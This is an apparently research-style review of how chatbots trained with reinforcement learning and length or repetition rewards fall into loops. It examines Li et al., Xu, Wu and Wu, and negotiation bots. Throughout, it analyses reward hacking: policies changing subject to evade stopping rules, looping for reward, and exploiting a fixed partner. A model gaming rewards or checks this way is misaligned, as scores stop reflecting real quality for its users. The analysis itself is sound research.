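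The short state makes the loop hard to leave. In utterance 4, B says "Twelve. What's your name?" after "Daniel." and "How old are you?" The reply makes sense, since B hasn't asked for A's name yet. In utterance 7, A gives the same reply after the same two utterances, but A already asked for B's name at the start. The policy's state contains only the last two utterances, so it must give each reply the same probability in both cases. A penalty that covered earlier utterances would therefore also make the sensible reply in utterance 4 less likely, unless the policy's state were lengthened too.

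The judges had little chance of noticing such a loop, because the simulated conversations they read were only five utterances long. The first five utterances of this conversation look like an ordinary introduction between two people who share a name, and the first question that is clearly out of place comes in utterance 7. Even if a conversation were in a three-utterance loop from the beginning, only two utterances would have repeated by the fifth. The 72% preference is good evidence that the openings of conversations improved, but it is almost no evidence about loops of this length.

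The training simulations also stopped after five utterances, too early to catch this kind of loop. The length test allowed two more, but neither of its rules would have ended this conversation early, so it would have received the highest possible score. Li and colleagues printed one example and didn't report how often such loops occurred before or after training, so it is unclear whether training made them more common or whether the chatbot's conversations just lasted long enough to reach them.

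### Short memory and a hand-written reward

Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the limited history they took into account. The example supports this explanation, since a chatbot with access to the first two utterances could have detected that it had already asked for the name. But a longer history would only make it possible to avoid the repetition. The reward would also have to favor avoiding it, and $r_2$ only penalizes similarity to the speaker's previous utterance.

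There was also little other reason to use a longer history. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that giving supervised chatbots more than two previous utterances improved their performance only very slightly. That finding concerns general performance, though, and in a loop the utterance that matters can be the third or sixth one back.

A second fault was that the new chatbot sometimes switched to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues saw this as a trade-off between relevance and repetition, which they balanced with fixed weights in the reward. Raising the weight on $r_2$ would penalize the chatbot more for staying close to its last utterance, but one of the easiest ways to avoid that penalty is to change the subject abruptly. A higher weight also wouldn't break a loop whose neighboring lines already differ.

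Li and colleagues considered the hand-written reward the fundamental problem, because no such formula can cover everything that makes a conversation good. Zhang and colleagues added terms that rewarded agreement and positive sentiment and penalized utterances likely to stall the conversation. The average conversation length on subtitles rose only from 4.38 to 4.64 utterances. In their example, the original method started repeating itself after 8 utterances and the extended version after 11.

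Li and colleagues wrote that the chatbot would ideally receive real rewards from humans. Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) soon tried a simple form of this in *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, where a user gave one character of feedback at each step. A person can object to being asked for their name a second time, even if nobody wrote a rule against it. But *Teaching Machines to Converse* points out that human rewards are expensive and hard to scale up, and reinforcement learning needs a great many of them.

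Li next replaced the human with a second neural network. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) describes a discriminator that learns to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue. The chatbot earns more reward when the discriminator rates its replies as more human. According to the dissertation, judges preferred this chatbot's single replies to those of the mutual information version by 62% to 18%, a much larger margin than the hand-written reward had achieved. They also preferred its simulated conversations by 72% to 10%, but these were only three utterances long, too short to show a loop that repeats every three utterances.

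## Xu, Wu and Wu (2018): expected conversation length as the reward

Xu, Wu and Wu included conversation length in the training reward, whereas Li and colleagues had only measured it after training. An action gets a higher reward if the simulated conversations that follow it last longer. Relevance makes up a smaller part of the reward. Repetitive loops could increase this reward, so Xu, Wu and Wu also added stopping rules.

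Reinforcement learning could change every word the 2016 chatbot produced, but in the 2018 system it changed only which of seven kinds of reply the chatbot gave. A separate network with fixed weights then generated the words of the reply.

### Seven kinds of reply

A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does. Xu, Wu and Wu designed seven for small talk. Six specify whether an utterance stays with the current topic or switches to a new one, and whether it is a statement, a question or an answer. An answer that switches topic responds to the previous utterance and then brings up something else. The seventh covers the rest, such as greetings and thanks.

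In one of their examples, two people try to arrange a meal, and one can't come to lunch because of a vacation. The question "You are already in vacation?" stays on topic. A statement that the speaker has just come back from Xiamen and wants noodles in the cafeteria switches topic. "What are you going to do for your vacation?" also counts as a switch, although most people would call it a natural follow-up. A context switch in this system can therefore be anything from a slight shift to a complete change of subject.

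The training data were 9 million conversations from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese web forum. Human annotators labelled only 500 conversations, with three people judging each utterance. When the annotators disagreed, Xu, Wu and Wu turned their votes into probabilities, so two votes for one dialogue act and one for another became 0.67 and 0.33. A classifier trained on 400 of the labelled conversations then labelled the rest of the data.

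The chatbot consists of two networks. The policy network takes the conversation as input and assigns a probability to each of the seven acts. The generation network takes the chosen act and the last two utterances and produces the reply. Both networks first learn to imitate the forum conversations through supervised training. Self-play then updates only the policy network.

This makes the learning problem much smaller. The generation network picks one of 30,000 words at every position, while the policy network picks one of seven options per reply. Sankar and Ravi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, took the same approach with a similar chatbot because REINFORCE becomes very unstable when there are too many possible actions, and because rewarding individual words tends to strip away the natural language that the model learned from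 people.

Freezing the generation network also limits what a length reward can do. The policy can only steer the chatbot toward or away from loops that the generation network already produces, so it can't train the chatbot to repeat a new phrase forever.

### Counting the utterances that follow an act

The reward for choosing act $a_i$ in state $s_i$ is

$$r(s_i, a_i) = 0.67\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{len}(s_i, a_i)] + 0.33\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{rel}(s_i, a_i)]$$

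The first expectation is the length of the conversation if the chatbot chooses this act now, and the second is the relevance of the replies. Neither has a formula, so Xu, Wu and Wu estimated both by averaging ten rollouts that start with this act. The rollouts differed because, at each turn, the generation network picked a reply at random from the five most probable replies it found.

For relevance, they trained a separate matching model to score how well a reply fits the conversation before it. Suppose a context switch leads to rollouts that average 9 utterances and a relevance of 0.6, while a statement on the current topic leads to rollouts that average 6 utterances and a relevance of 0.9. The reward is then about 6.2 for the switch and about 4.3 for the statement. The switch gets the higher reward despite being much less relevant, because the relevance score can't exceed 1 and a full point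 of relevance adds only as much reward as half an utterance.

REINFORCE then increases the sum of these rewards over a conversation:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r(s_i, a_i)\Big]$$

Each reward in this sum already includes the conversation's whole expected length, so a longer conversation increases the sum both by making each reward larger and by adding more rewards. A simpler objective would give each utterance a constant reward, as in the +1 per turn example, and so count each utterance once.

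### When a rollout ends

The expected length depends on when the researchers end a rollout. Xu, Wu and Wu used three conditions:

1. Three utterances in a row are near copies, meaning that each has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the next.
2. One speaker nearly repeats itself in two consecutive turns, meaning that $\cos(e(u_{t-1}), e(u_{t+1})) > 0.9$, where $e(u)$ is the vector that represents utterance $u$.
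3. The conversation reaches 20 turns.

Xu, Wu and Wu explained that either kind of repetition very likely means the conversation has fallen into a "bad infinite loop". The third condition guarantees that every rollout ends, even if the other two are never met.

The rules resemble the 2016 length test of Li and colleagues, which also ended a conversation when a speaker repeated itself. Comparing vectors can also catch a repetition in different words, which the earlier test could miss because it counted shared words. But the earlier test also ended the conversation at the first dull reply, which the 2018 rules do not do. A chatbot that moves from "I see" to "OK" to "I think you are right" can therefore keep earning reward for length if its vectors stay far enough apart.

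The bigger change is that in 2018 the rules helped to determine the reward, so training could respond to them. In 2016 they were used only to score a finished chatbot. The policy learns to increase the length of a rollout, which is the number of utterances before the first detected repetition, unless the rollout reaches the maximum length.

*WeaSuL* (2021) describes similar rules for self-play training. Its simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user model end at a dull reply, at two consecutive utterances that match by more than 80%, or at 20 turns. The rules on dull and repetitive replies apply only once the conversation has reached the average number of turns in the training data. Repetitions before that point go unpunished, but a single chance repetition can't end the conversation early. By contrast, a conversation can end after three utterances under the rules of Xu, Wu and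 Wu.

Xu, Wu and Wu state the stopping rules for the rollouts, but they don't say whether the training conversations, over which they summed the rewards, also had to follow those rules. If the rules didn't apply to them, a repetitive conversation could still have received a reward at every step, although each reward would have been small.

### Longer conversations with copies and with people

Xu, Wu and Wu compared three chatbots. The first was their own version of the 2016 method, with a new list of eight dull replies based on frequency in the forum data, including "Are you a man or a woman?" The other two used dialogue acts, one with supervised training only and the other with supervised and then self-play training.

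For the self-play test, two copies of the same chatbot held 1,000 conversations, each starting with a real forum message. For the human test, five native speakers each held 100 conversations with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which one they were talking to. The chatbot always spoke first, and all three used the same opening messages from the test data.

| Chatbot | Average length in self-play | Average length with people |
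|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Dialogue acts, supervised training only | 7.36 | 5.24 |
| Dialogue acts, trained for length | 7.87 | 5.58 |

Most of the increase in conversation length came before training with the length reward. In self-play, the supervised chatbot with dialogue acts had conversations 3.00 utterances longer than the 2016 method's, and training for length added another 0.51. In conversations with people, the corresponding gains were 0.70 and 0.34 utterances.

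The first step combines several changes, because the 2016 method has no dialogue acts and was trained with different rewards. Only the second step isolates the effect of self-play training, because the two chatbots in the lower rows use the same generation network and started with the same policy.

Xu, Wu and Wu noted that the improvements were smaller with people than in self-play, and suggested training directly on conversations with people. The gap was mainly in the first step. The second step lengthened conversations by about 7% in self-play and 6% with people, so the effect of the length reward carried over fairly well to conversations with people.

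The effect is small, though. They report that both chatbots with dialogue acts held significantly longer conversations than the 2016 method, but they give no significance test for the difference between those two chatbots. If conversation lengths with people had a standard deviation of 3 utterances, a difference of 0.34 between two groups of 500 would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is borderline.

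The self-play test also used the same stopping rules as the training, so a policy that has learned to avoid triggering them will score high whether or not the extra utterances are any good. Long conversations in self-play don't require a length reward. In *Chat More If You Like*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a policy that picks a cue word for each reply from about 1,000 frequent words, while the network that writes the replies stayed fixed. Their reward measured how well the cue word fitted the conversation and how relevant the reply was, over a set number of simulated turns. They counted simulated turns only to evaluate the finished chatbot, and they report longer conversations than the 2016 method produced.

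The conversations with people are weaker evidence than they seem, because both the testers and a program could end them. Testers could end a conversation when they thought it couldn't continue, for example because a reply was irrelevant or repetitive. The program ended it when the chatbot's next reply had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with its previous one, which is the second stopping rule from training.

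Xu, Wu and Wu printed six of these conversations, two for each chatbot, and the program ended five of them. In one of its two conversations, the chatbot trained for length asked whether pharmacies sell enzyme powder and how much it costs. The tester replied that they do and that it isn't expensive, and the chatbot then asked the same question in slightly different words. In the other, it asked about the side effects of heavy makeup, the tester replied that their skin might suffer, and the chatbot asked about side effects again.

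Six examples are too few to show how often this happened. But if the program ended most of the 500 conversations too, the human test also largely measured the time until the first detected repetition. Training on this rule would then have improved the chatbot's results even if people enjoyed its replies no more than before.

### More changes of subject

The chatbot's clearest change in behavior was switching topics more often. After training for length, the share of self-play conversations with at least one context switch rose from 65.4% to 94.4%. In conversations with people, it rose from 38.1% to 48.1%.

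The figures could be lower with people even if the policy behaved the same way, because it had fewer acts to choose. In self-play it chose an act for about seven utterances per conversation. With people it did so for only about two, because the tester wrote half of the utterances and the opening came from the data. A chatbot that switched topic one time in three, regardless of the situation, would do so at least once in 94% of conversations with seven choices and in 56% of those with two.

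Xu, Wu and Wu argued that switching is what makes the conversations last. They showed that in self-play, conversations with a context switch were much longer than those without:

| Chatbot | Share with a switch | Average length with a switch | Average length without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 65.4% | 8.66 | 4.78 |
| Trained for length | 94.4% | 8.18 | 2.67 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policy has more chances to change the subject in a longer conversation. In one that ends after three utterances, it has only two chances. The same pattern would therefore appear even if changing the subject had no effect on length.

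The table also shows that the overall average length rose from 7.36 to 7.87 after training, even though conversations with a topic switch and those without one both became shorter on average. The gain came entirely from the chatbot switching topic more often, since conversations with a switch were longer on average than those without.

The replies became more uneven in quality. Three judges rated replies to given contexts as 0 if they didn't fit or made no sense, 1 if they were acceptable but not very informative, and 2 if they were relevant and informative.

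| Chatbot | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 0.75 |
| Dialogue acts, supervised training only | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 0.96 |
| Dialogue acts, trained for length | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 0.93 |

Training for length reduced the share of acceptable replies by about nine percentage points. The share of bad replies rose by about six points and the share of good, informative ones by about three, so the mean rating fell slightly, from about 0.96 to 0.93. Taking the mean gives equal weight to the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. If a bad reply is worth nothing, the trained chatbot is better overall only if a good reply is worth at least three times as much as an acceptable one.

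Other measures improved slightly. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.200 to 0.223, and the replies had slightly more word overlap with what people had written on the forum. A chatbot that changes the subject more often would be expected to use more varied words, so the higher ratio doesn't show whether the changes of subject were welcome.

### Keeping people engaged or avoiding the rules

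Xu, Wu and Wu thought the side effect arose because the policy had learned to give up some relevance in the current reply to keep the conversation engaging later. They admitted that replies that switch topic can be nonsense. In their example, a tester told the supervised chatbot to eat more ice cream. It replied that it had even eaten *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of fantasy novels, and the tester ended the conversation.

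People do change the subject to rescue a conversation. Yao and colleagues describe this as a normal reaction to signs of discomfort, and it was part of their reason for letting a policy choose the conversation's direction. The human test also gives this account some support, because the conversations became slightly longer even though testers could stop whenever a reply seemed irrelevant.

But switching topic is also the easiest way to avoid the stopping rules. Of the policy's seven acts, those that switch topic introduce the most new words. In their replies, 15% to 17% of the words had not appeared in the preceding conversation, compared with 4% to 9% in replies that stayed on topic. New words make an utterance less likely to resemble the speaker's previous one, and so less likely to end the rollout. The policy would therefore learn to switch topic even if everyone found the switches annoying.

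The drop in questions fits this second account. Sankar and Ravi imagined that a policy trained for length and engagement would learn to answer "how old are you?" with "why do you ask?", because a question keeps the other speaker talking. They didn't test this, since their reward measured only how easy a reply was to answer. In the self-play conversations of Xu, Wu and Wu, the share with at least one question fell during training, from 36.5% to 32.4%. At least 62% of the trained chatbot's conversations must therefore have contained a switch but no question.

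In self-play, a second copy of the chatbot always replies, so the chatbot doesn't need to ask a question to get an answer. Questions that stay with the topic also had the smallest share of new words, at 3.8%, so they were risky under the repetition rules. People do need a reason to reply, and in conversations with them, the share containing a question rose from 17.7% to 22.3%. The policy had the same weights in both tests, so the difference must come from the situations it was in, but the figures are too coarse to explain it further.

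The two accounts can both be true. A chatbot that avoids repeating itself is more pleasant to talk to, and the rules reward that when they work as intended. The accounts differ when an on-topic reply would have been fine but the policy changes topic anyway, because changing topic is less likely to shorten the rollout.

Some fairly easy experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. One is to generate, for each switch in self-play, the reply that the best on-topic act would have produced. If these replies would often have triggered a repetition rule, switching is mostly a way to avoid the rules. Another is to retrain the policy with a higher similarity threshold, so that only nearly exact copies end a rollout. Switching should then become rarer if it mainly protects against the rules, but stay common if it is valuable because it opens up a richer conversation.

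Neither of these would show what people want. To find that out, testers would have to talk to the chatbot without the automatic repetition check, so that only they could end the conversation. At random points, the chatbot would either switch topic or stay with it. If people stayed longer after the switches, Xu, Wu and Wu would be right about engagement, and the loss of relevance they measured might be acceptable. Comparing the same points in the conversation would also correct for long conversations containing more switches by chance.

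### No training run without the rules

Xu, Wu and Wu expected loops and guarded against them from the start. They had good reason to, since their version of the 2016 method fell into loops quickly even without a length reward. In one conversation, one copy said it came from Shanghai, the other replied "I come from Shanghai too", and the first answered with the same sentence.

Xu, Wu and Wu don't report a run that used the length reward without the repetition rules, so they didn't demonstrate that the reward makes a chatbot loop. It plausibly would have, since a chatbot that repeated itself up to the 20-turn limit would have received the highest possible length reward. But the policy could reach such a loop only through its choice among seven acts, and the frozen generation network, which drew its replies at random, might have kept interrupting it.

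Testing this would require training two copies of the same supervised chatbot, one with the repetition rules and one with only the turn limit, and counting how often each repeats itself before and after training. The count would need a different definition of repetition from the one in the rules, because a policy trained under the rules has learned to score well on them.

The published averages rule out the possibility that the trained policy found a loop that the rules miss and used it all the time, since its conversations would then have run to 20 turns. They averaged 7.87, so at most about a third of them can have reached the maximum, and probably far fewer did. The repeated questions about enzyme powder and side effects are a different failure, because they shortened the chatbot's conversations instead of lengthening them. The supervised chatbot made the same mistake when it asked a tester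 twice how often she had used a foundation.

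## Which loops the stopping rules miss

The stopping rules of Xu, Wu and Wu reliably catch only loops with a period of one or two utterances. In a longer loop, the rules usually compare different lines, so a rollout can keep repeating until it reaches 20 turns. The loop about names and ages that Li and colleagues found in 2016 is a good test case, but Xu, Wu and Wu did not run their rules on it, so the numbers below come from analysis rather than an experiment.

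### The names-and-ages loop under the 2018 rules

From its second utterance on, that conversation cycles through "Daniel.", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?" The rule against a speaker repeating itself compares utterances two places apart, and the rule against three near copies in a row compares adjacent ones. Both rules miss this loop because the lines they compare are always different.

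The rollout would still end early if two of these lines happened to have a cosine similarity above 0.9. This could happen because the vectors come from a network that learned to write replies rather than to measure similarity. Otherwise the loop runs to 20 turns.

Xu, Wu and Wu don't mention rescaling the length, so suppose that it enters the reward as a plain count and that relevance lies between 0 and 1:

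| Rollout | Length | Relevance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names-and-ages loop, irrelevant replies | 20 | 0 | 13.40 |
| Names-and-ages loop, fully relevant replies | 20 | 1 | 13.73 |
| Fully relevant conversation that ends at 8 turns | 8 | 1 | 5.69 |
| "See you later" loop | 5 | 1 | 3.68 |

The "See you later" loop ends at the third "See you later", which triggers both repetition rules. The names-and-ages loop receives more than twice the reward of the good eight-turn conversation, and the gap is wider when rewards are summed over a whole training conversation. If training conversations end where rollouts do, the loop is rewarded for 19 choices and the good conversation for 7, for totals of about 255 and 40.

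Relevance has too little weight to close this gap. A full point of relevance is worth half an utterance, but it would have to be worth more than 12 for the good conversation to outscore even an irrelevant loop.

The loop would probably still be relevant, since each reply fits the one before it. An age follows the question about age, and a name follows the question about the name. The matching model learned relevance by distinguishing real replies from randomly chosen ones, which are rarely copies of earlier lines, so this training did little to lower its scores for copies. If the loop gets full relevance, it earns exactly as much as a perfect 20-turn conversation.

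The 2018 policy may not sustain this loop, because the frozen generation network draws each reply at random from its five most probable ones. To reach 20 turns, the loop has to continue for 16 utterances after its first pass. The chance of this is less than one in 100 billion if only one of the five replies continues the loop each time, and 2.8% if four of the five are near copies that continue it. Sustained loops are a greater risk when training can change how replies are generated, because it can then make the looping replies more probable.

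### Loop period and comparison distance

In a loop of $p$ different lines, two utterances $d$ places apart are copies only if $d$ is a multiple of $p$. Checking for copies at distances 1 and 2 therefore catches only loops of one or two lines. Adding distance 3 catches the names-and-ages loop but not a loop of four different lines. Checking only at distance 12 would catch loops of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 lines, but only after 12 utterances of looping, and it would miss a loop of five lines.

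The 2018 rules catch some longer loops because a loop can contain the same line twice. If one speaker alternates between two questions and the other always answers "Yes", the loop repeats every four lines, but the rules catch it because the answers are two lines apart. Comparing lines two apart also ends an ordinary conversation in which someone answers "Yes" to two questions in a row.

### Words, vectors and lists of phrases

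How a rule measures similarity matters as much as which utterances it compares. In one simulated conversation that Xu, Wu and Wu printed, a speaker asks whether there are any interesting places in Singapore, then repeats the question in its next turn and adds that it wants to take a tour there. In the English translation, the two utterances share 7 of their 13 distinct words, or 54%. But the later one contains every word of the earlier one, so dividing by the length of the shorter utterance gives 100%. A threshold of 80% therefore means little without the formula. Comparing vectors avoids this problem and can also match paraphrases, but makes it harder to tell why two utterances score above 0.9.

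*WeaSuL* combines word matching with a list of nine dull phrases and a limit of 20 turns. The names-and-ages loop would probably pass, because the chatbot's consecutive replies differ and none is an obvious candidate for the list. Even a "See you later" loop could continue for a while, because these checks begin only after a conversation passes the average length of the training conversations, 7.9 turns in one dataset and 9.4 in the other.

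*WeaSuL*, though, doesn't directly reward looping, because its reward is learned from three quality scores and not from length. The score for consistent flow is higher when the chatbot's last two replies are more similar, whereas Li and colleagues had rewarded less similar replies. A verbatim repetition gets the best possible flow score, so the other scores and the stopping rule have to discourage it. Judges preferred the resulting simulated conversations to those of a GPT-2 model in 76% of comparisons on one dataset and 71% on the other, but *WeaSuL* doesn't report how many loops occurred.

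Two systems compare a reply with everything said before it and penalize repetition instead of ending the conversation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Graph Grounded Policy Learning for Open-Domain Conversation Generation*, trained a small-talk chatbot that plans its replies on a graph of keywords. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, trained one that asks people to donate to a charity. Neither system rewarded conversation length.

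| System | Compared utterances | Counts as repetition | Consequence | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, length test | Same speaker, consecutive turns | Over 80% of words shared | Conversation ends | Below 8 |
| Xu, Wu and Wu | Three in a row; same speaker, consecutive turns | Cosine similarity above 0.9 | Rollout ends | 20 |
| *WeaSuL* | Chatbot's consecutive replies | Match above 80% | Conversation ends | 20 |
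| Xu, Wang and colleagues | Reply and all earlier utterances | Over 60% of words shared | Penalty of 5 | 8 |
| Shi, Li and colleagues | Reply and all earlier sentences | At least 50% of distinct words shared | Reward of −2 | None stated |

### Comparing all earlier utterances

The obvious repair is to compare each utterance with every earlier one. A 20-turn conversation has 190 pairs of utterances, and the 2018 rules compare only 37 of them. Comparing the rest takes trivial extra computation but causes more false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of non-repetitive pairs score above the threshold, independently of each other. The 2018 rules would then end about 9% of good 20-turn conversations early. Almost all of these false alarms would come from the 18 comparisons between a speaker's consecutive turns, because a match between neighboring utterances counts only if the next two neighbors also match.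 If a match in any of the 190 pairs ended the conversation, about 61% of good conversations would end early. The designers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then more paraphrases go undetected.

Such a rule would wrongly end the names-and-ages conversation at the fifth utterance, when the second speaker to be asked for a name also answers "Daniel." The answer copies an earlier line, but it's a sensible reply to a question this speaker has not answered before. A threshold of 60% shared words would end the conversation even earlier, at "Twelve. What's your name?", because three of those four words appeared in the opening question, even though asking the question back is normal politeness.

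Comparing each utterance only with the same speaker's earlier ones works better here. It requires 90 comparisons in 20 turns. With a 60% threshold for shared words, this rule stops the conversation at the seventh utterance, where one speaker asks for a name it has already been told. If only exact copies count, the rule stops it at the eighth. Stopping at the seventh reduces the loop's reward to at most 5.02, less than the 5.69 for the good eight-turn conversation.

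A speaker could still get around the word threshold by asking "Who am I talking to?" the second time. Comparing vectors might catch this, but a threshold low enough to catch it would probably also stop many follow-up questions on the same subject.

Some exact repetitions are necessary. Shi, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks to be reminded how to donate, in which case the chatbot should repeat its earlier sentence. They therefore added a second check, which counts a repeated question as repetition only if the user has already answered it, and a repeated statement only if the user didn't ask for it. If the chatbot kept track of names, this check would allow the question in the fourth utterance of the names-and-ages conversation and reject the one in the seventh. But the check depends on classifiers that label each utterance, and theirs had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy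 with a maximum of 1) of only 0.66 and 0.62.

### Penalizing repetition instead of stopping

A false alarm does less damage if it subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward than if it ends the conversation. Stopping a conversation at the fifth utterance when it would have reached the twelfth lowers the 2018 reward by 4.69. A penalty also lets the chatbot recover from a repetition. But each further utterance adds 0.67 to the estimated reward, so if the penalty were below 0.67 per repeated utterance, looping would still increase the reward.

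Xu, Wang and colleagues subtracted 5 for a repetitive reply and added 0.5 for perfect relevance to the preceding message. They also rewarded well-connected keywords in the graph by adding 8,000 times the keyword's PageRank, which measures how central it is. PageRank scores normally sum to 1, so an average keyword among their 4,000 would earn 2. A keyword with 3.5 times the average PageRank would earn 7, and the extra 5 would cancel the penalty.

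In 100 conversations with a simulated user, the chatbot's ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs was 0.31. When the researchers let the policy choose from all keywords instead of only those linked to the user's message, the ratio fell to 0.08, apparently with the penalty still in place. The policy had started choosing common keywords more often. The penalty therefore didn't guarantee varied language, but it may have prevented loops, since a chatbot can use the same stock replies in every conversation without repeating itself within one. The researchers did not test the system without the penalty.

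Word overlap also misses replies that reuse a sentence pattern with different words. In one printed conversation with a person, the chatbot says it wants to eat a dish too, and two replies later it says it wants to have a dog too. In translation, these replies share only a third of their distinct words.

Another approach is to penalize repeated words directly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) describes a negative reward for words that the chatbot used in its own previous turns, with exceptions for stop words (very common words like "the") and question words. This covers loops of any period and still lets the chatbot ask many questions. But a chatbot that talks about noodles for several turns is penalized each time it repeats the word "noodles", which encourages it to change the subject.

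Shi, Li and colleagues trained a chatbot on recorded human conversations. At each turn, the chatbot wrote ten candidate replies and received a reward for each. The conversation then continued with what the human had actually said, so a loop could never build up during training. Non-repetitive, consistent replies earned a reward of 2, or 3 if they used a persuasion strategy, and the human reply earned 10.

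They then had 50 people talk to each version of the chatbot and rate how non-repetitive it was on a five-point scale:

| Version | Non-repetitiveness |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.17 |
| With a filter that removes repetitive and inconsistent replies | 3.25 |
| With the filter and a model that imitates an expert's choice of replies | 3.78 |
| With both, after reinforcement learning | 3.50 |

Removing the replies the detector flagged barely changed the ratings. The biggest improvement came from imitating the expert, who had picked out acceptable replies in only ten conversations. Reinforcement learning with the repetition penalty seems to have made the chatbot slightly more repetitive, though with 50 people per version this may be chance. The share of candidate replies that passed the detector was 85.3% without reinforcement learning and 84.4% with it.

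An earlier version of their reward failed more clearly. It rewarded replies that the imitation model selected, but that model tended to favor common sentences, so the chatbot learned to produce common sentences all the time. This reward hacking led to repetitive language even though the chatbot was not rewarded for length.

### Lower limits and rescaled length

Lowering the limit from 20 to 8 turns reduces the loop's maximum reward to 5.69, the same as for a fully relevant eight-turn conversation, so the loop can tie with good conversations but no longer beat them.

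A low limit also removes the incentive to make good conversations longer. The forum conversations that Xu, Wu and Wu used for training averaged 7.68 turns, and some had as many as 50, so a limit of 8 would end many conversations sooner than people would. The policy would also get no feedback on turns after the eighth, when a person might still be talking to it.

Dividing the length by 20 puts it on the same scale as relevance, but a loop can still outscore a relevant conversation. With the same weights, an irrelevant 20-turn loop earns 0.67, while a fully relevant eight-turn conversation earns about 0.60. A fully relevant conversation needs at least 11 turns to score higher than the loop. If the loop's replies also count as relevant, it earns the maximum of 1.

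Adding other terms to the reward can further reduce the influence of length. *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* (2017) combines length with the appropriateness of each reply, the depth of the conversation and the information gained. Information gain is the most promising of these against loops, because a speaker who repeats old lines presumably adds no information. Its effect depends on its weight relative to length.

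### Endless changes of subject

None of the repetition checks catches a chatbot that says something new and unrelated in every turn. Under the 2018 reward, 20 such utterances score 13.4 even with zero relevance, as much as the irrelevant loop. Stricter repetition checks increase the incentive to use this strategy, because returning to an earlier subject becomes more likely to trigger them.

Designers can't simply forbid changes of subject, because people often change the subject. Of the 500 forum conversations that annotators labelled for Xu, Wu and Wu, 78.2% contained at least one context switch. Switches occurred in consecutive turns in 43.7%, so a rule that ended a conversation after two switches in a row would stop almost half of these conversations.

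Xu, Wang and colleagues instead rewarded keywords close in the graph to those used earlier in the conversation. Without this reward and the one for well-connected keywords, the coherence of the simulated conversations fell from 1.33 to 1.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. But a repeated keyword is as close as possible to its earlier use, so a reward for coherence alone would again favor loops. It also needs a repetition penalty, and the balance between the two determines how far the chatbot can stray from the subject before its total reward falls.

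## Keeping self-play close to human language

Besides checking conversations for repetition, researchers have restricted the chatbot itself so that training can't move it far from human language. Xu, Wu and Wu used the strictest restriction by freezing the generation network, so training couldn't change its wording at all. Other systems let training change the wording but keep the conversation partner fixed, or penalize the chatbot for departing from the supervised model.

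### A fixed partner in negotiation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained chatbots to negotiate. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls), but each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. They chat until one declares a deal, and then each separately states the split. If the two statements conflict, both players score zero. The reward was the chatbot's own score, so a longer conversation earned nothing extra.

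Lewis and colleagues first trained their chatbot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practice against a copy of itself. When both copies kept learning, their language diverged from human language. The researchers mention this in one sentence, without transcripts or measurements, so it is unclear whether the copies repeated themselves or drifted in some other way. The copies might drift because the reward doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings. If one copy starts saying "hat" when it wants a book and the other adapts, both still score.

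Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one copy learn. The other stayed fixed after supervised training, so it could respond sensibly only to messages like those people had written. They also added one supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. They didn't test the two measures separately. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which also pairs a learning speaker with a fluent listener, notes that a fixed listener largely prevents such drift in meaning, although a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

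The chatbot's language stayed fairly close to human language. Its perplexity on messages that people had written in other negotiations rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a lower value means the model predicts the human messages better. Lewis and colleagues add that part of the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse language.

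But the chatbot also learned to exploit its fixed partner. The table gives its average score followed by its opponent's, with failed negotiations counted as zero. In the last row, the chatbot also simulated the rest of the negotiation before choosing each message.

| Chatbot | Scores against supervised chatbot | Agreed | Scores against people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
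| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the supervised chatbot but lowered it by 0.4 against people, because people more often walked away without a deal. Lewis and colleagues found that the chatbots trained or run to maximize their score tended to rephrase the same demand in every turn. The supervised chatbot gave in to this more readily than people did. The version in the last row averaged 7.2 turns with people, compared with 5.3 for the supervised chatbot. So a chatbot can become repetitive and hold longer conversations without any reward for length, even if its partner is fixed and its English is fluent.

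Another option is to separate the bargaining strategy from the wording, much as the 2018 small-talk system separated dialogue acts from replies. According to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), He et al. showed in 2018 that this separation avoids the degenerate behavior of end-to-end reinforcement learning and leads to more agreements.

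### One question, asked again and again

The small-talk chatbot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* was also trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself. Each simulated conversation began with a sentence from the training data, and each side then had three turns, making seven utterances in all. The researchers kept the conversations short because longer ones more often degenerated and went off topic.

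The chatbot lost reward for repeating words and for toxic language. It could earn reward for positive sentiment, asking questions and replies similar in meaning to the other speaker's message. None of the rewards measured conversation length.

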